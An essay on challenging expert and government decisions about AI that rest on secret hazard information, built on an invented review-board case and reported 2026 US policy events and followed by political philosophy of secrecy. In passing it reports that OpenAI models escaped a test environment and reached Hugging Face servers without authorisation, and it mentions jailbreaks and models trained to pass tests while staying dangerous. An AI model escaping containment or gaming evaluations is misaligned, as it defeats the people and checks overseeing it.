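# Challenging expert decisions that rest on secret hazard information

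## Why is it hard to challenge a decision whose reasons are secret?

Governments, regulators and expert panels sometimes restrict a technology, a company or a person and refuse to publish their reasons. The reasons may be state secrets, may include information that belongs to a company, or could help someone cause harm. Such decisions are hard to reconcile with two practices of modern government. The first is reason-giving, in which officials state the grounds for a decision so that those affected, or a reviewer, can test them. The second is contestation, or challenging a decision before someone who can change it, on grounds the decision-maker must answer.

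In an invented case, a company of sixty people has trained an AI model and wants to let anyone download it. Developers in its country cannot release a model of this size without approval from a review board of scientists and security officials. The board runs a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can give real help with serious harm, for example in biology or hacking. A week before the launch, the board writes to the company that it is refusing approval because a classified test showed a serious danger, and that it regrets it can say no more.

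The board may be right. The model may have produced a working method for making a virus spread more easily, and including the transcript in an appendix would then do the damage the board wants to prevent. But the testers may also have used an early version of the model, or marked an answer as dangerous when a student could find it in a textbook. The company cannot tell which happened, because the board would have sent the same letter in each case.

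### What the challenger loses

To contest an official decision, a person normally needs notice of the decision, the reasons for it, the evidence behind those reasons, a chance to answer, an independent reviewer, and a remedy. Secrecy undermines some of these more than others.

The company has notice that the board stopped its release, and it has a very vague reason, "serious danger." That reason doesn't specify whether the danger involves biology or hacking, how severe it is, or whether changing the model would fix it. The company sees none of the evidence. It can formally respond, but it has to guess what it is responding to, and it may send the board forty pages about biology when the testers were worried about hacking.

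Keeping the reasons secret is a problem for accuracy as well as fairness. The company's engineers know the model better than anyone on the board does. If they could read the test record, they might see within minutes that the testers had the wrong version, which a judge reading the record alone would probably miss.

An independent reviewer may still be available, but with limited powers. Robert Timothy Reagan (2013) explains in *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for American federal judges, that those judges automatically have access to the classified information they need to decide a case. But they cannot overrule the decision to classify it, and sometimes they do not look at it. In *United States v. Reynolds*, three civilian observers died in the 1948 crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report, which the Air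 Force would not show even to the trial judge. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. It thought the widows should have accepted an offer to question the surviving crew instead.

When secret evidence can't be used, a claimant can also lose the chance of a remedy. Reagan describes courts dismissing some claims because the claimant could not prove them without state secrets, and others because the defendant needed state secrets for its defence, though some cases continue without the missing evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided a dispute over a stealth aircraft for the US Navy. The government had ended the contract and wanted $1.35 billion back, while the contractors said it owed them $1.2 billion. The answer depended on whether the government had held back secret knowledge from the contractors, so the Court granted neither claim and left both sides as they were.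 In the invented case, doing the same would not be neutral, because the ban would stand.

Courts have developed partial substitutes for what the challenger loses. In a closed material procedure (CMP), a judge can decide a case partly on closed material, which is evidence that the court may use but one party, the excluded party, may not see. The excluded party may receive a gist, which is a summary of the secret case. It may also have a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents its interests in closed hearings but takes no instructions from it. Cleared counsel are the party's own lawyers, who see secret material on condition that they do not pass it to the client. A cleared reviewer is any judge, official or outside expert who may see the secret material to check the decision.

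### Three grounds for secrecy

How much these substitutes can do depends on why the reasons are secret in the first place.

The board's letter relied on state classification. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules for classification in the United States. An official with authority to classify must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, so the results of a government test qualify but a company's private tests of its own model ordinarily do not.

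The official who classified information can declassify it, and so can that official's successor or a supervisor with the same authority. Records of permanent historical value also lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies, but that is too late to help a company with a launch next week. Giving a judge or lawyer clearance to read the information is faster. Secrecy is meant to keep the information from an adversary, so showing it to someone the state trusts adds little risk. Access is harder to arrange when an ally's intelligence service supplied the information, because under originator control, whoever supplied secret information decides who else may see it.

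Obama's order also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide an error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. A company like the hypothetical one would struggle to use this rule. The order encourages authorised holders, who already have access to the information, to challenge its classification. Outsiders can ask an agency to review a document for release, but only if the information is not the subject of pending litigation. A company may therefore have lost this option by suing over its ban.

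Hazard information is true information whose spread would help someone cause serious harm, such as a working attack method. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His catalogue includes even film spoilers, so hazard information is a small, especially dangerous part of it.

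How much a decision-maker can explain depends partly on which of Bostrom's kinds of hazard the information poses. A data hazard lies in specifics, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, so the board could tell the company a good deal about one and hold back the details. An idea hazard lies in a general thought, such as Bostrom's example of using fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even a one-sentence summary of an idea hazard may reveal all of it. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which pointing to a potent possibility adds risk even when the information is already public, because it saves an adversary the work of searching. Concealment can also draw attention, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Anyone who reads the board's terse letter learns that this model can do something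 worth hiding.

A minister can declassify a pathogen's sequence but cannot make it less dangerous. The danger falls over time only if defences improve or the knowledge becomes common anyway. Under Obama's classification order, American agencies may keep information classified beyond the usual 25 years if it would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and the key design concepts of such weapons are exempt from automatic declassification even at 50 years. Letting a vetted expert check the board's work helps, but the information remains just as dangerous, and each new reader could leak it or use it.

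In the invented case, the company already has the model, so it could run its own tests and might come across the same result. Keeping the transcript from the company therefore protects the world less than keeping it from the public does, and the board would need a further argument for doing both. It might say that sixty employees are too many, or that the company's computers are not secure. The company could answer these claims only if it knew the board was making them.

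Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. He also noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to doubt insiders who demand protection from scrutiny.

The remaining ground for secrecy is commercial confidentiality, which protects a business from its competitors. Bostrom lists this separately as an intellectual property hazard, in which a rival obtains a firm's know-how and weakens the firm's position. The owner can lift the secrecy at any time, and it tends to weaken as products age. A security clearance usually does little to help, because the concern is that a competitor will see the information. A binding promise of confidentiality from someone with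 no stake in a rival firm is more useful. Suppose the board had relied on a private laboratory's proprietary test. The laboratory could choose to disclose the details, and if it refused in order to protect its income, that would be a much weaker reason for withholding them from the company than the danger of revealing a recipe for a virus.

In practice, the grounds for secrecy overlap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, requires them to publish safety documents but lets them redact, or remove, passages first. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer may redact to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it has removed, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years.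 The justification matters because each ground for secrecy has to be lifted separately. A transcript of a model planning a cyberattack could be a state secret, a hazard and a trade secret at once. If the company then waives confidentiality, the transcript stays secret on the other two grounds.

### The standard, the evidence and the decision itself

In the hypothetical case, the board hid its evidence. A decision-making body can also hide the standard it applied or the fact that it made a decision.

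SB 53 illustrates how a public standard helps a challenger. The law, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a catastrophic risk partly by numerical thresholds: a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes the risk from information publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer facing that rule can start building its case before it sees any evidence, by looking for the same information in a public source such as a textbook. If the standard were secret, the developer could not do this or design its next model to comply.

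The standard behind a decision is sometimes secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August but had not released it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the companies that had read it were the big ones. Hiding a standard is usually harder to defend than hiding evidence, because a standard such as a threshold of fifty deaths doesn't reveal how to cause them. Publishing a detailed test protocol is riskier, since a developer could use it to train a model to pass the test while staying dangerous.

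When even the existence of a decision is secret, the party it affects gets no notice of it and so cannot use the other protections. In *Totten v. United States*, an old American precedent that Reagan recounts, a claimant sued for the unpaid wages of an alleged Civil War spy, and the Supreme Court would not allow the suit because the existence of such a contract was itself a secret. Press reports may not help the challenger. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* describes a more recent case, *United States v. Zubaydah*, in which the Court held that judges cannot declare classified information outside the privilege merely because it seems to be public already, if the government has never officially confirmed or denied it. For the AI company, the equivalent would be a confidential instruction to its cloud provider to stop renting it computers. The company would think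 it had lost a supplier and look for another, without knowing there was anything to appeal.

### Two kinds of challenger

The company is the party directly affected, and it complains that the board was too strict. Members of the public may also want to challenge the board. A hospital researcher who had hoped to use the model may think the danger is exaggerated. A biosecurity specialist may think the board missed a danger in another model that it approved after an equally secret test.

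In American federal courts, these outsiders must establish standing, the right to bring the case, before secrecy becomes an issue. They have to show an injury that the defendant's conduct caused or probably will cause. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a general legal, moral or policy objection is not an injury, and that causation is ordinarily much harder to establish when someone challenges the government's regulation, or lack of regulation, of somebody else. The Court had taken the same approach earlier in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, in which conservationists objected to projects abroad that they said threatened certain species. It found that even if the threat was real, they had not shown that it would harm any of their own members. The Court explained in the opinion, which Open Casebook reprints in part, that when the government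 acts on A and B complains, the harm to B usually depends on what A does next.

Secrecy makes standing even harder to prove. *Lujan* also required claimants to support their standing with specific facts once the other side asks for judgment without a trial. The biosecurity specialist would have to show that the approved model is dangerous and that the danger probably reaches her. The best evidence of whether the model is dangerous is in the board's closed file, but she cannot get into court to ask for that file without the kind of facts it contains.

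Secrecy means that a board's wrongful approvals get less scrutiny than its wrongful refusals. A developer whose release is wrongly stopped has a reason to object, lawyers, and a strong claim to standing. If the board wrongly allows a release, the developer is content, and the people at risk may not know about the danger.

Members of the public can also request government records without proving an injury, but this route is limited. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the White House framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026, but the administration then declined to produce key documents. Under Obama's order, an agency may classify a previously undisclosed document after someone requests it, if the document meets the usual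 tests and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision.

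## Which government decisions about AI already rest on secret reasons?

The framework that Protect Democracy wanted to read comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order itself is public, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed federal agencies to build a secret test of AI models and to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to submit models to that test.

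### The test and the framework

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, so it is a dangerous capability evaluation that covers hacking but not biology. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to judging a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both, which would mean that one official sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

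A developer may start the testing process by asking the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

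The order has no provision for a model that turns out to be alarmingly good at hacking. It does not let the government block a release, and section 3(c) rules out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also gives developers no appeal. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

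The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official confirmed this to reporters but would not describe the contents. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official explaining that the material might be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the White House's AI framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), and in early August the White House presented the final text to invited companies. It did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they are essentially relying on memory, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Even a company inside the process might therefore struggle to prove that officials had departed from their own rules.

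Outsiders know the framework's contents from leaks, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects. The framework reportedly applies to closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, if their advanced capabilities could put national security at risk. It apparently does not define these terms clearly. It excludes open models, so it would not cover the invented company of sixty people, which wanted to let anyone download its model. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who used it, and the developer's employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model, so a developer might not know whom to complain to.

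The standard's threshold is classified, and the White House has not released the unclassified procedure. The evidence from any test is also secret. A court could read Trump's order, but it would have almost nothing else to review unless a developer brought it a dispute about a particular model.

### The testing centre stops publishing

Until June, the public could read some of the government's own test results, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published assessments of advanced models it had tested. Government testing was also expanding, and in May the department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

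About a week after Trump signed his order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026) relays the story in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* and says the newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who gave the instruction, and says the halt would last until the agencies had put the new order into effect. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, about the reported halt. None of this is an official confirmation or denial.

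By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

A halt in publication hides evidence without restricting any company, so it is hard to see who could challenge it in court. But it may deprive a company of evidence it needs later. If officials say a model is too dangerous to release, an obvious answer is that models already on sale can do the same things, and a government laboratory's published results would be good evidence for that. Anthropic was making this kind of argument within days of the reports about CAISI.

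### The export order to Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor sales to China and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). This one was far broader. Anthropic needed a licence to give the models to any foreign person anywhere, even one of its own employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

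Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. In a statement in The Star's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), it blamed the order on a "misunderstanding" and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about reported ways to jailbreak the models, or get around their safety controls. The company considered these weaknesses minor and thought other developers' models had them too.

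Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis. The public knew about the decision only because Anthropic had announced it. Reuters reported in *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the decision. Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security suggested that the department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on what the threat was, how it could be removed, and how likely other models were to face similar restrictions. The department could have given most of that guidance without describing how to carry out the jailbreak.

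The letter was a legal command, unlike a request under the framework, so it gave a court something to review. Its legal basis was also open to question. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter an unprecedented use of laws on transferring sensitive technology, which the department had extended to merely using a model. The company Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June. A week later the department lifted the controls, after first letting an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again.

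The restriction lasted 18 days, and few courts could examine secret evidence and rule that quickly. According to Just Security, the department's power most likely came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress exempted decisions under that Act from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. If so, a challenger would mainly have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

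### Can a voluntary scheme bind a company?

In late June, about two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. According to Protect Democracy's memorandum, the government requested this without issuing a public order. OpenAI may have shared the government's worries, but it had also just seen a competitor withdraw its best models at ninety minutes' notice.

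This is the best evidence so far that a scheme can be voluntary in law but hard to refuse in practice. Section 3(c) of Trump's order limits only what that section authorises, while section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers. A developer that turns down the 30-day review, or ignores a request that follows from it, could still receive an export letter. But the evidence is limited to one order and one agreement, and nothing public shows that officials linked the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that major developers may decline to take part and leave gaps in the government's coverage. Semafor pointed out in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that companies the White House did not brief may have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

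If developers do comply with officials' requests, a challenger has little to contest in court. American courts generally review an agency's action only once it is final, meaning that it settles someone's rights or duties or has other legal consequences. A finding that a model is "covered" arguably does neither, because the developer remains free to release the model. A customer who loses access then faces the problem from *Lujan*, because the harm came through the developer's decision to hold the model back.

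However, courts have sometimes judged a government notice by its effect rather than its label. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission had no power to ban books, but a distributor stopped selling the listed titles and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that the notices were informal censorship and that the publishers could challenge them.

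An AI developer or its customers might try the same argument, although how far releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled. They would also need evidence of what officials had asked for. The publishers in *Bantam Books* could show the judges the commission's notices, but a request made in a private meeting may leave no document that an outsider can obtain.

### The lawsuit over the records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, which works to prevent American government from becoming more authoritarian, sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the terms, participants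 and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government had set up under the same order to coordinate the repair of software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. By the end of August no agency had produced a record, and on 1 September Protect Democracy sued. It argued in its complaint that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify." It wanted the agencies to release what they could by 30 September and to justify withholding the rest. It was in a hurry because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and an ordinary lawsuit would end only after several more rounds of secret review.

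The first documents arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the government had released 132 pages and redacted nearly everything of interest. He learned mainly that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms AI companies had received for GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

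On 30 October the cyber director's office sent the refusal that The Information reported. The office, writing for all four agencies, said it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. The letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes one entry, a seven-page Word file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The office withheld it under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Freedom of Information Act.

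Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged government communications, such as internal deliberations. The Exemption 1 claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken loosely, or the document may include some classified details. Someone may also have classified it after Protect Democracy requested it, which Obama's order allows in some circumstances. The Exemption 5 claim is odd because the framework was finished and the White House had already shown it to companies outside the government.

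A judge can test these claims, because the Act puts the burden on the agency to justify its refusal and lets the judge read the documents in private. This lawsuit is therefore a direct way to bring the framework before a court. But the judge would decide only whether the public may see the framework. It would take a separate case to decide whether the framework is lawful or whether the NSA has judged a particular model correctly.

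### The arguments over secrecy

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the classified test. A published hacking benchmark would help developers train their models to pass it, and could show foreign adversaries which attacks American agencies can recognise. The test also gathers valuable secrets in one place, and the Congressional Research Service warned that malicious actors might target the model details and threat data that federal systems would hold. Trump's order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection when developers hand over unreleased models. The scheme is voluntary, and few developers would take part without such promises.

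The Federation of American Scientists accepts much of this. It would keep the benchmark classified and leave final decisions with cleared federal agencies. But it objects that no outsider with the right expertise can catch the NSA's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers' money. It also wants the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible without them.

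The case for secrecy is much weaker for the procedure around the test, since knowing how long a review takes or what qualifies a trusted partner would not help anyone write malicious software. In a 9 September letter to Trump, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition said the framework "must be public". Stan described the coalition as left-right and noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Critics in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

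Protect Democracy went further in its records request, raising the possibility of favouritism and citing press reports about the president's interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. It gave no example of a donation affecting a review, but argued that the public cannot rule this out while the criteria and participants are secret.

Protect Democracy also argued that secrecy hinders safety work. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis based on some 1,300 transcripts. Outside researchers cannot tell whether the government's review checks for behaviour like this. Axios' sources said the framework has no process for companies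 to report such incidents publicly before a model's release.

The Hugging Face reports show that people can explain a dangerous event in detail without waiting years. But they describe an attack that is over, and OpenAI set out new safeguards at the same time. Publishing a list of the attacks that a model can still carry out would be riskier.

### The cryptography findings

A restriction reported in early December 2026 rested on hazard information. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secure. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

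The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said they had limited who could see the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

A useful summary is hard to write in a case like this. Naming the affected method would tell skilled attackers where to look, which is Bostrom's attention hazard. But cryptographers outside the two companies cannot check the claim that there is no immediate threat without knowing which method it concerns. The standard for deciding that a finding is too dangerous to share is not public either.

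There is also no obvious decision to challenge, because the companies restricted access to their own research and the NSA reportedly made only a request. The agency's motives are hard to judge from outside, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and an unrepaired weakness can help it break in.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research down, arguing that nobody can count on discoveries staying within one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). If she is right, restricting the findings gains time only until someone else makes the same discovery, and people who rely on the affected methods cannot use that time to replace them unless someone tells them which methods are affected.

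## Can a secret reason still justify a decision?

The hypothetical review board was right to stop the release if its testers saw the model design a more contagious virus. But the board has given the company nothing it can examine, accept or dispute, so the company can fairly say that nobody has justified the decision to it.

How much secrecy matters depends on what reasons are for. Giving reasons serves at least four purposes. It improves decisions, because officials who have to explain a choice tend to think harder about it. It restrains abuse, because officials would be ashamed to write down some motives. It shows respect for the person bound by the decision, who receives a justification as well as an order. And it lets the public judge how officials use their power. A reason that only insiders hear may serve some of these purposes but not others.

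### The publicity requirement

Immanuel Kant made the classic argument against secret grounds in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is "incompatible with publicity". One of his examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour to connect its own territory. It could not announce this principle, because other small states would unite against it.

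Kant's test permits some secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test is hypothetical. Officials must act on a principle that they could make public, but they need not publish every action they take under it. Passing the test doesn't prove that a principle is just.

The result depends heavily on how the principle is worded. If the police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects would leave beforehand, so a principle that includes the date fails. "The police may keep the dates of raids secret" passes. The philosopher David Luban suggests that a principle's failure counts against it only if people would have a morally good reason to frustrate it. Gangsters have no such reason to hide from a raid, but developers would have a good reason to resist if a board announced that it blocked releases to protect a favoured competitor.

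The invented board could openly declare that it stops models that give serious help with a biological attack and that it withholds the details. A corrupt board could declare the same principle to hide its real one. The corrupt board's real principle fails Kant's test, but the company can't use the test to find out what that principle is.

The political philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason is that people who exercise political power should rely on reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. "This model could help someone kill thousands of people" is that kind of reason, because it does not depend on a religion or a disputed view of the good life. The content of the board's reason therefore meets this standard, even though the evidence for it is secret.

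A secret standard fits Rawls's theory less well. He wanted principles of justice that people can know and apply, and that they can see others following. He meant the basic principles of a society, but the argument extends naturally to a regulator's threshold. A developer cannot comply with a rule it has not read, and nobody outside the board can check that the rule is applied evenly. Rawls argues partly from citizens' strong interest in understanding and endorsing the constraints they live under. Critics such as Joseph Raz doubt that this interest is so strong. Someone who agrees with them might think that a competent board that prevents a pandemic owes the company very little explanation.

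### Power that people can contest

Philip Pettit bases his argument on freedom instead. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do, as with a slave who has a kind master. Pettit calls this condition domination. States interfere in people's lives all the time, through taxes and prohibitions, so he has to explain how a state could avoid dominating its citizens. He answers that its power must track their interests, and that they must be able to contest it effectively.

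To contest a decision, people need a channel for their complaint, a forum that will hear it, and a basis for making it. They have a basis only if officials decide on grounds that others can uncover and dispute. The company may have the channel and the forum, since it can send a form to an appeal judge. But it has no basis, so it can tell the judge that the board is wrong but can't identify the mistake.

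Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" in his later book *On the People's Terms* (2012). People who lose out from a decision should be able to attribute their loss to bad luck, without having to suspect that someone with power over them wished them ill. The board's letter fails this test because a hostile board would have sent the same one. The unexplained export order to Anthropic left room for the same suspicion.

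Pettit did not want every challenge heard in public. He thought popular debate was a bad way to settle some of them, and that tribunals and professional bodies would do better. His theory is therefore compatible with a closed hearing, but it is much harder to reconcile with one in which the challenger doesn't know what to argue, unless someone who has seen the secret reasons for the decision can argue on the challenger's behalf.

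### Secrets the public has agreed to

The political theorist Dennis Thompson made the best-known defence of secrecy in a democracy. Some policies that citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in the open, yet citizens cannot hold officials to account for what they cannot see. Thompson (1999) argued in *Democratic Secrecy* that a secret may be legitimate if the decision to keep it was itself public and open to debate. For example, a legislature could openly debate whether the board may withhold test transcripts, for how long, and who should check them, while the transcripts themselves stayed closed.

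Gutmann and Thompson (2004), in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, argue that officials must give reasons that citizens can understand and assess. They accept that secret intelligence can meet this requirement if there are good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration defended partly with intelligence that the public could not see. Critics later challenged the administration's reasons and found them inadequate. Gutmann and Thompson concede that an earlier challenge would have been better for democracy.

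A late challenge is more useful when the decision can still be undone. The board can lift its refusal next year, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, which is a reason to let the board act first and answer challenges afterwards. The company would reply that in a year its model will be out of date and it will have run out of money.

The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska raises a deeper objection in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). If the public agrees that officials may keep secrets once a threat is serious enough, officials may argue for a lower threshold when an unforeseen threat arrives, then lower it again for the next one. Her example is the British Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The government blocked their release with a veto meant for exceptional circumstances, and the Information Commissioner observed that such disclosures would by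 definition always count as exceptional.

Mokrosinska concludes that necessity cannot justify secrecy in advance. At most, it can lead to what another philosopher, David Owen, calls vindication. The community vindicates officials when it looks back and finds that, all things considered, it has no reason to regret what they did, even though they did wrong. On this view, a board that says "you would agree if you could see the file" is asking for approval that it might deserve only later.

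Her objection is strongest against open-ended exceptions. Legislators can write narrower ones, like the redaction rules in California's SB 53. The American testing framework is further from Thompson's ideal because it rests on a presidential order rather than a law that Congress debated. Even under a narrow rule, the public has agreed only to a type of secret, so somebody still has to check that a particular refusal belongs to that type.

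### Secret evidence and secret law

Thompson's defence works better for evidence than for standards. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, gives an example from policing. Hardly anyone objects when a judge issues a search warrant in secret, but most people would find it intolerable if the law on when the police may search a house were also secret. When only the warrant is secret, citizens still know the law and can vote to change it.

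The American government has nevertheless kept rules secret in some of its most disputed programmes. After the attacks of September 2001, it relied on secret legal interpretations for warrantless surveillance and for interrogations that included torture. It also hid the basic criteria for adding people to the No-Fly List and removing them. A traveller on the list could learn at the airport that she was not allowed to fly, but could not look up what she had to prove to get off it.

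Manes grants that officials have practical motives for keeping rules secret. Publishing a rule can reveal the programme it governs or help people get round the rule. But secrecy also makes a rule easier to bend. Jonathan Hafetz, whom Manes discusses, found that secret laws often take the form of fluid standards that widen officials' discretion. If the board's only standard is "serious danger" and nobody outside the board has read the guidance on applying it, the board can adjust that guidance to suit each case.

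Manes judges a secret law by how strongly it affects people outside government, how novel it is, how much detail the public gets, how long the secrecy should last and how deep it goes. The NSA's classified threshold for a "covered" model does badly on several of these. It is new, companies have to plan around it, and the public knows little more than that it concerns hacking. It does better on depth, because the public knows from a published order that the threshold exists.

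The law professor David Pozen explains in *Deep Secrecy* (2010) why a secret's depth matters. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are hiding something, and deep if they don't know there is anything to ask about. Most secrets lie in between, depending on how many and what sort of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The board's letter creates a shallow secret, whereas a confidential instruction to the company's cloud provider would create a deep one.

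Thompson's defence can only cover shallow secrets, because the public cannot debate a practice it has never heard of. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that an action that would be wrong if done openly could be right if done in secret, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that this opinion should also stay fairly secret. An official who agreed with him could hardly say so, and the people affected could never contest the policy.

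Manes wants American courts to adopt a constitutional "clear statement rule" against secret law. Under such a rule, judges would not read a statute as permitting secret law unless Congress plainly said so. Legislators who wanted secret rules would then have to argue for them in public, which is what Thompson's defence requires.

### Reasons that never leave the government

Suppose a legislature has openly approved the secrecy and the board has written out its full reasons in a classified file. The file may be useful even if nobody outside government ever reads it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes the most developed case for this in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020). She accepts that public reasons are almost always better, but argues that secret reasons are better than none.

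Officials who must write a justification have to gather evidence, weigh alternatives and check the legal limits on their power. People at several levels of the agency, and perhaps in other agencies, then criticise and rewrite the draft. Purely selfish reasons are hard to put in such a document. Deeks expects most officials to balk at a secret order to invade an oil-rich country simply to make the president richer.

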